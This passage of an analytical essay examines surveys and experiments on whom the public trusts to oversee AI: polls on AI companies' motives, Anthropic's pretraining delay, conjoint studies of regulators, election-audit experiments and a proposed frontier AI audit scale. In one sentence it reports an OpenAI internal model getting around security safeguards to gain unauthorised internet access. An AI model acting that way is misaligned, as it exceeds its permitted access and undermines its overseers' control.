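The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults while the models were unavailable. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) gives these results, with a margin of error of 2.8 points:

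| What Verasight asked | Favourable to the companies | Unfavourable | No clear side |
|---|---|---|---|
| The motive behind AI companies' proposed regulations | 9%: mainly to protect the public | 43%: mainly to benefit the companies | 15%: both equally; 33%: not sure |
| Whom they trust more to determine whether "the model" is safe | 14%: Anthropic | 30%: the US government | 56%: not familiar enough |
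| Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes | 15%: AI companies | 49%: the government | 35%: not sure |

The questionnaire and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) date the interviews to 18 and 19 June. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) gives 18 to 29 June, probably by mistake. If the two-day range is right, the survey measured opinion within a week of the government's order.

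The wording matters for two of the answers. The option that called the proposals self-serving also explained how they might benefit companies, by favouring "established players" and blocking competition, which could suggest the theory to people who had never thought of it. The question about trust referred to "the model", and the published questionnaire shows no introduction identifying it. More than half of respondents said they didn't know enough to answer, so the finding that twice as many people trusted the government as trusted Anthropic reflects the views of a minority of Americans.

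Party also affected that answer. Among Republicans, whose party controlled the government, 38% trusted the government more and 9% trusted Anthropic more. Democrats leaned the same way, but less strongly. The parties hardly differed on who should have the final say, with 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans choosing the government. Younger people were the most suspicious of companies' motives. Among adults under 30, 53% called the proposals self-serving, compared with 39% of those over 65.

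Most people who doubted the companies' motives were still concerned about the danger. Verasight asked about AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure, and only 10% of respondents were not at all concerned. Even if all of them were among the 43% who called the companies' proposals self-serving, that would leave 33 points, so at least three-quarters of that group were concerned about the attacks that Anthropic had warned of. By the same arithmetic, at least seven in ten of the group supported outside review of powerful models before release, which 89% of all respondents favoured. However, the question on outside review had no "not sure" option, and people tend to agree with safety requirements that place no burden on them.

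Respondents were also more likely to say that social media companies do more harm than good (51%) than to say the same of AI companies (37%). Verasight didn't ask whether respondents thought a platform had suppressed them, so the survey can't show whether experience with social media feeds made people suspicious of Anthropic.

### What makes a warning expensive to fake

People learn nothing from a safety warning, or from a denial of shadowbanning, if the company would issue it whether or not it were true. Economists call an action a costly signal if it would be worthwhile only for someone telling the truth.

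Suppose that withholding a model brings a company publicity worth P and costs it sales worth S. If the model is harmless, the company gains by withholding it only if P exceeds S. If the model is dangerous, withholding it also spares the company harm worth H, such as lawsuits and blame, so the company gains if P + H exceeds S. The public learns something from the decision only if S lies between P and P + H.

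Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety warning brings a company publicity worth $300 million and, if the model is dangerous, avoids $1 billion in harm. If the company gives up $500 million in sales, people should believe the warning, because only a company with a dangerous model would give up that much. If it gives up only $200 million, the warning is not evidence of danger, because a company with a harmless model would do the same for the publicity.

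Outsiders can rarely estimate these amounts. A company without enough computers to serve every customer would lose little by restricting a model, and one that expected to release a similar model within months would only delay its sales. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. That may be true, but his own credibility is in question here.

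Other actions are harder to fake, for different reasons:

| Action | Why a company with a harmless model would struggle to copy it |
|---|---|
| Publishing flaws that the model found | Software maintainers can check them, and a weak model would have few to offer |
| Giving the model to an outside tester | The company can't control what an independent tester concludes |
| Admitting a safety failure | The admission damages the company's reputation and may bring legal trouble |
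| Supporting a law that lets the government block its models | The law would bind the company after the publicity had faded |

Evidence of a danger is also separate from evidence of good motives. The OpenBSD flaw shows that the model could find flaws, even if Anthropic cared only about publicity. Support for a strict law is evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't fully rule out regulatory capture, because a large company can bear the cost of compliance more easily than a small one.

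Amodei has conceded that publicity won't repair the industry's reputation. In August, in a passage Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that most people consider the claim that AI will cure cancer deceptive, and that what would work is "actually curing cancer". A company can't prove a safety warning right in the same way, because a catastrophe it prevents never happens.

### The November training delay

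On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explained that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

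At the same time, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into improving later ones.

The six-week delay seems to have set back progress by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. He estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and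 the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These figures measure safety benefits rather than lost revenue. But a delay that barely slows a company also requires little sacrifice, so it is weaker evidence of sincerity than its length implies.

The timing gave sceptics more reason for doubt. Anthropic had made its stock market debut 11 days earlier, after raising a record $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether this was "safety-washing", since the company might just have finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose Anthropic if its public statement were a cover story. A third said the staff transfers would be a real sacrifice even if the pause were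 not.

OpenAI's delay that autumn is easier to believe. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. That explanation embarrassed OpenAI, and a company looking for good publicity would probably have chosen another. Anthropic's decision may reflect more foresight, but that gives outsiders less to verify.

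Amodei writes that Anthropic now works with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They could check when the company had originally scheduled pretraining, whether the computers reserved for it were used in November to train something else, and what the transferred staff are doing. No evaluator appears to have published an answer by early December.

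## AI audits and regulators: what surveys and experiments say about whom the public believes

Evaluators working inside Anthropic could check whether its training delay was real, but their findings would reassure the public only if people believed them. The same is true of findings from a government institute that tests models. Researchers have used several large surveys to ask people whom they trust to oversee AI, and a few experiments to test what makes an audit convincing. Most of these studies cover "the government" or "technology companies" in general, and none covers a particular overseer such as the UK AI Security Institute or METR.

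### American confidence changes with the party in power

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. Of these, 67% had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share with little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly was 59% in both years. These totals moved little, but the parties changed places, as Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows:

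| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt the government, but under Donald Trump, Democrats were 13 points more likely to doubt it. The reversal had appeared by March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, when 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI, according to a Pew survey cited in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*.

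The most likely explanation is that many people based their answers about AI regulation on their opinion of the president. If so, a government testing office could lose the trust of one party's supporters and gain the trust of the other's when the administration changes, even if its work stays the same. Confidence in companies moved in the same direction within each party, though by less. Respondents may have come to associate AI companies with Trump, or their view of one institution may have influenced their view of the other. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

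People can also doubt that the government will regulate AI "effectively" without doubting its honesty. A Democrat who expects Congress never to pass an AI law would say she has no confidence, but she might still believe a government scientist who reported that a model could help people make weapons. O'Neill's complaint about polls applies here too. Her test of what people do suggests more trust in the companies than the survey answers do, since 49% of the adults in the same survey use chatbots.

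Republicans and Democrats disagree less about whether AI needs oversight. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, describes concern about AI as bipartisan and finds the lack of polarisation striking because the parties are divided on almost everything else. The partisan swing in Pew's figures is therefore probably more about who regulates AI than about whether anyone should.

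### Britain and other countries

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a survey in which Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries, in March and April 2025, whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. In the United States, 31% said they did, the lowest share of any country surveyed and just below Japan's 32%. Britain was fourth from the bottom at 39%, and the global average was 54%. Singapore had the highest share at 81%.

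The exact levels depend heavily on the question. In a Pew survey from the same spring, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, 13 points more than Ipsos found, and 47% didn't. It is safer to conclude that Americans and Britons trust their governments on AI less than most other people do than to rely on any single percentage.

Some people also trust foreign regulators. Pew found that 43% of Americans trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, nearly the same share as trusted their own government. Across the 25 countries surveyed, the median was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

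Low trust in the regulator did not make Americans want less regulation. In a 2025 survey covering all 50 states, which Stanford HAI also reports, 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far. The rest weren't sure, and party made little difference. Some of the 41% may have been expressing distrust of the government, since people who think officials serve the industry would expect weak rules.

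### Whom people would put in charge

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. They asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered six or higher and 48% chose ten.

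They then asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, private firms, no oversight and "none of the above", which was the most common answer. Among people who chose something else, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

Sargent and his colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. Some respondents may instead have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. The list also left out nonprofit organisations, although the earlier question had given one as an example of an overseer, so the answers don't show how many respondents would have chosen a nonprofit evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research.

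The wording also limits what the survey can show about auditors. The question allowed only one answer, so someone who wanted a company to operate AI systems and an independent inspector to check them could not choose both.

Rating oversight one point more important was associated with about 1.23 times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", and about 1.12 times the odds of choosing the US government. It was also associated with about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. Respondents who worried about China leading in AI leaned towards the US government and private firms instead.

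### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

People who say they trust nobody can still prefer one way of regulating AI to another. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, measured such preferences with a conjoint experiment in December 2025. Each of 14,239 people in seven countries compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

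The table shows how many percentage points more often people chose a proposal when one feature changed. Differences marked "n.s." are too small to distinguish from chance.

| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Technology firms instead of government | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4 (n.s.) |
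| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0 (n.s.) | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0 (n.s.) | −1.6 (n.s.) | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3 (n.s.) | −10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | −2.9 | +2.9 |

The purpose of the rules mattered about four times as much as who made them. Based on the combined effects, people would choose a proposal for international safety rules made by governments about 59% of the time, and one for national, pro-innovation rules made by companies about 41% of the time. The American government's approach in 2025 was closer to the second, and Americans liked it least.

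People slightly preferred government to companies, but this preference disappeared in the workplace questions. The experiment also didn't measure what people think of auditors, because "technology firms" meant companies writing their own rules and no proposal offered an independent body to check a company's claims.

About 39% of respondents failed a deliberately difficult attention check. Those who passed had slightly stronger preferences, so careless answers probably made the effects look smaller than they were.

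Public support for an overseer may depend on whom people think it protects. Lundgren and Tallberg found a preference for safety when regulation protected people from harm. But when Ipsos and Google asked people in 21 countries to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI and protecting industries through regulation, 58% chose the advances and 41% chose protection, according to Stanford HAI. Respondents may be willing to give up some innovation for their own safety but not to protect threatened businesses.

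### What an audit adds to a company's word

Only one of the experiments tested audits of AI directly. Researchers gave 3,002 people information about AI audits and used a conjoint design to see how audits affected opinions of firms. Participants thought better of audited firms but valued self-audits less than audits by outsiders. The results appear in a conference abstract that gives no effect sizes.

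Ranking external audits above a company's own is sensible, because the company can decide what its own audit examines and whether anyone sees the result. But without effect sizes, readers cannot tell how much better an external audit does, or whether it persuades people who already distrust the company, whom an audit most needs to reach. An average gain could come entirely from people who were neutral before.

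Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked a related question without mentioning audits. In February 2024 they had 600 people in Singapore rate short descriptions of nameless AI companies. Each description combined five features, each with three levels, and the analysis used 27 ratings per person. Compared with the worst level of the same feature, these changes raised a company's average rating by the following amounts:

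| What the company did | Gain in rating |
|---|---|
| Explained fully how its technology works | 1.82 |
| Explained it selectively | 0.87 |
| Foresaw the technology's benefits to society and used customers' feedback | 1.52 |
| Foresaw the benefits but ignored feedback | 0.69 |
| Followed international standards instead of its own | 0.62 |
| Followed national standards instead of its own | 0.47 |
| Built technology that works in many complex settings | 0.14 |

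These gains are substantial, since a company with the worst level of every feature would score about 2.9. Heeding feedback alone added 0.83 points (1.52 minus 0.69), nearly as much as a partial explanation did. That fits Tyler's claim that people value having a voice. External standards scored higher than internal ones, as external audits did over self-audits, but the difference between national and international standards was small.

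The large effect of explanations is less encouraging than it looks, because participants read only that the company provided full explanations and saw none that they could understand or check. Prissé and colleagues infer that explaining the technology publicly builds confidence by itself. A careless company could apparently gain the same confidence by publishing explanations.

The participants, whose average age was 32, came from Telegram groups for research volunteers and live in the country whose public trusts its government most on AI. External standards may reassure people less where the public thinks poorly of the bodies that set them. Participants also had no history with these companies, whereas someone who believes that OpenAI secretly switched her chatbot to save money would judge any explanation from OpenAI with that belief in mind.

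### What election audits suggest

Researchers know more about election audits. After many American elections, officials recount a sample of the ballots by hand or machine to check the original result. In *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count*, Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) gathered the results of these audits for the election that Trump falsely claimed to have won. They note that states differ enormously in how they conduct and report audits.

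*What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with 2,000 Americans, run through the polling firm YouGov. In the first, everyone read that a Democrat had won a presidential election. One group also read that an audit had left the outcome unchanged. Two other groups read this too, and were told that the audit had found a difference in the vote count, of 0.02% for one group and 1% for the other.

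Mentioning the audit alone had no detectable effect. Adding that it found an error of either 1% or 0.02% slightly raised people's confidence that the candidate with the most votes had won, by about the same amount in each case. Perhaps people took a specific figure as evidence that somebody had actually counted. Neither figure detectably changed how accurate and secure people thought the election had been.

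In the second experiment, people chose which of two counties had the more reliable result. The researchers varied the audit's size, its findings, who conducted it, what happened to the results, who won and which office was at stake.

- Publishing the results raised confidence more than any other feature, and keeping them from the public lowered it most.
- Auditing 10% of the ballots inspired more confidence than auditing 1%.
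- An outside contractor raised confidence, while state and local officials made no detectable difference.
- Finding 0, 10 or 100 wrongly counted ballots had no consistent effect.

How an audit was done thus mattered more than what it found, provided, Jaffe and colleagues say, that the errors are not exceptionally large. Their main comparison could not test that condition because it included no errors above 100 ballots. They kept the numbers small partly to avoid misleading people about real elections. They asked separately about a candidate who wins by 1,000 votes when an audit changes the count by 10, 100 or 500.

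Outside contractors appealed to Republicans and independents, but Democrats trusted them less. The researchers attribute this to a partisan review in Wisconsin and a similar one in Arizona, where Republicans hired a company called Cyber Ninjas in 2021 to re-examine the presidential vote. A few bad examples apparently turned Democrats against outside auditors in general. Independent AI evaluators could lose support the same way if a politician hired a sympathetic one to attack a company, or if opponents portrayed them as partisan, as opponents of the Stanford Internet Observatory did.

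### Why AI audits may be different

Some of this probably carries over to AI audits. Voters can't watch most of a vote count and the public can't watch a model being tested, so people judge by what they can see, such as who did the checking and whether the results were made public. The AI audit experiment also found that people give more weight to checks by outsiders.

But a ballot audit, unlike most AI audits, has a right answer. Two people who recount the same paper ballots should reach the same total, and the public understands counting. AI evaluators, like the researchers who studied TikTok, can only report what their tests picked up. AI audits will often have to conclude "we looked and did not find it", which is a weaker statement than "we recounted and the winner won".

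The findings also differ in importance. An error of 100 ballots usually leaves the winner unchanged, so voters can sensibly ignore it. A finding that a model helps people attack hospitals would be more like an audit that overturned the election. The experiments on small discrepancies don't show how the public would react to such a finding.

The most troublesome difference between election audits and AI audits is how safely they can be published. An election office can post its audit online at almost no risk, but someone who tests AI systems for dangerous abilities cannot. Publication reassured voters more than any other feature of the audits, and AI auditors will find it the hardest to offer in full.

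### What an AI audit could offer in 2026

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose rigorous third-party checks of leading developers' safety and security claims, with secure access to non-public information. They argue that publishing more cannot build well-founded trust by itself, because many details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. Financial auditors work similarly, reading private accounts and publishing a conclusion.

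The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, using more non-public information and relying less on its statements | Recommended near-term goal for the leading companies |
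| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

No AI audit in early 2026 could rule out deception by the company, which is what a suspicious person would most want ruled out. The AAL scale makes that limit explicit, and a published grade would let a reader distinguish a brief test from a deep inspection. But most people won't know the scale and may hear only that a company "passed an audit". If external audits generally win trust, as the abstract suggests, an AAL-1 audit might earn nearly as much trust as an AAL-2 audit, though nobody appears to have tested this.

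Under the proposal, auditors would examine a model's behaviour before release, as well as how the company uses its models internally, protects them from theft and makes safety decisions. Their conclusions would expire when a model changed enough to invalidate them. Full reports would go to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, while the public might get a summary with sensitive parts removed.

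Much of the plan concerns whether auditors would deserve trust. At present, companies usually set the terms of access in individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can influence what evaluators examine, when they do it and what they publish. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want to make auditors less financially dependent on the companies they inspect, and to create a body that audits the auditors. The last idea addresses O'Neill's question of who guards the guardians. The plan's many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who know the obstacles at first hand but whose organisations would gain from more demand for audits.

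Government testing in the United States is more secretive. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about it.

Officials can reasonably withhold the test questions, but they seem to have less reason to hide which models they tested, under what terms, or how often a test led to a delay. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the government would report a bad result, so a good one is weak evidence. In the election experiment, unpublished results inspired the least confidence. Applying that finding to AI testing is an extrapolation, and people may tolerate more secrecy about weapons than about ballots.

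### Whether distrust of companies reaches their overseers

The third step in the argument was that distrust of a company spreads to the people who check it. Lundgren and Tallberg come closest to testing this directly, because they asked the same people about their confidence in technology companies and in their government, and whether AI requires regulation.

Confidence in technology companies and confidence in government had a correlation of 0.44, so someone one standard deviation below average in the first would be, on average, 0.44 standard deviations below average in the second. Distrust spreading from one to the other could produce this correlation, but so could a general lack of confidence in institutions or a habit of choosing low numbers on every scale. The figure also pools seven countries, so it could partly reflect people in some countries trusting everyone more than people in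 others do.

Confidence in technology companies had almost no correlation (0.04) with agreement that AI requires regulation. After adjusting for age, education, country and other attitudes, people with high confidence in companies supported regulation slightly more than people with low confidence. This difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was in a second analysis that counted only whether people agreed.

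People who distrusted companies had a stronger preference for government over technology firms as the rule-maker than people with high confidence in companies, though even the latter leaned slightly towards government. Confidence in the government also strengthened this preference. These comparisons were exploratory, not planned in advance. They suggest that distrust of companies can push people towards a public regulator, while distrust of the government has the opposite effect. The same people often distrust both, so the two effects may largely cancel out.

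In Verasight's June survey, most people who doubted AI companies' motives still wanted outside review of powerful models. But people can support a regulator without believing its findings. Someone might want the government to test every model and then dismiss a result she disliked.

The election research comes closer to that second question. Most Democrats thought that officials miscounted fewer than 1% of ballots, but only 13% of Republicans agreed, and most Republicans put the figure above 5%. Yet the two parties held similar views about audits, which a large majority of respondents thought were good at detecting errors. Elections differ from AI in many ways, but here Republicans' distrust of the count did not spread to auditors in general, only to a particular kind that politicians had made controversial.

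In another experiment on election audits, *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence*, researchers randomly assigned people to see graphics about one jurisdiction's audit or a graphic about recycling. The audit graphics raised confidence in that jurisdiction's elections, but the initial findings suggest that they did not raise confidence in elections elsewhere. If AI audits work the same way, a good audit of one company would do little to raise trust in others.

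Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, argue against treating trust as a single quantity that carries over from one institution to another. They analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 national samples of the World Values Survey. General optimism about science and technology best predicted whether someone thought AI was good for humanity. Several kinds of trust also mattered, but in ways that varied between countries. They cite earlier work on content moderation in which distrust of human moderators could make people trust AI more.

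A user who thinks that biased employees are burying her posts might welcome an automated moderator or auditor as fairer than a person. Flanders and Nungsari can't test this because they asked people about AI's effect on humanity, not about overseers or whether they wanted AI to replace any institution.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies measured both whether people believe platforms suppress their posts and whether they trust an AI overseer. The closest substitute for the first is distrust of "technology companies", a category that includes chip makers and phone companies as well as social media platforms. People can also distrust these companies over privacy or prices without thinking that one has hidden their posts.

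The simplest improvement would be to add two questions to a survey such as Lundgren and Tallberg's. The first, like the CDT's question, would ask respondents whether they believe a platform secretly restricted them in the past year. The second would ask whether they would believe an outside tester's report on an AI model. The answers would show whether the two beliefs are correlated, but not whether the first causes the second.

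An experiment could test the cause. Researchers would recruit people who did and didn't believe that a platform had suppressed them. They would randomly show some participants a true story about a platform that denied restricting users and later admitted it, and others an equally embarrassing story about a technical failure. Everyone would then read a report on an AI model, written by the company that made it, an auditor the company had paid or a government institute. Half of the reports would call the model safe and half dangerous.

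Participants would say how much they believed the report and, separately, what powers the tester should have. If distrust spreads, the story about the false denial would make people less willing to believe outside testers as well as the company. If distrust creates demand for oversight, the story would raise support for giving testers more power. Both effects could occur together.

Each group would need about 390 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a small difference between two groups (0.2 standard deviations). Four groups would therefore require about 1,570 people who believe they have been shadowbanned. If 9.2% of social media users hold that belief, researchers would have to screen about 17,000 users to find them, somewhat more than Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.

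Studies need to include reports of danger as well as reports of safety to distinguish people who distrust overseers from people who distrust only good news. Someone who thinks auditors are corrupt might doubt both kinds of report, but someone who suspects only that companies hide problems would doubt the reassuring report and believe the alarming one, and might strongly support independent testing.
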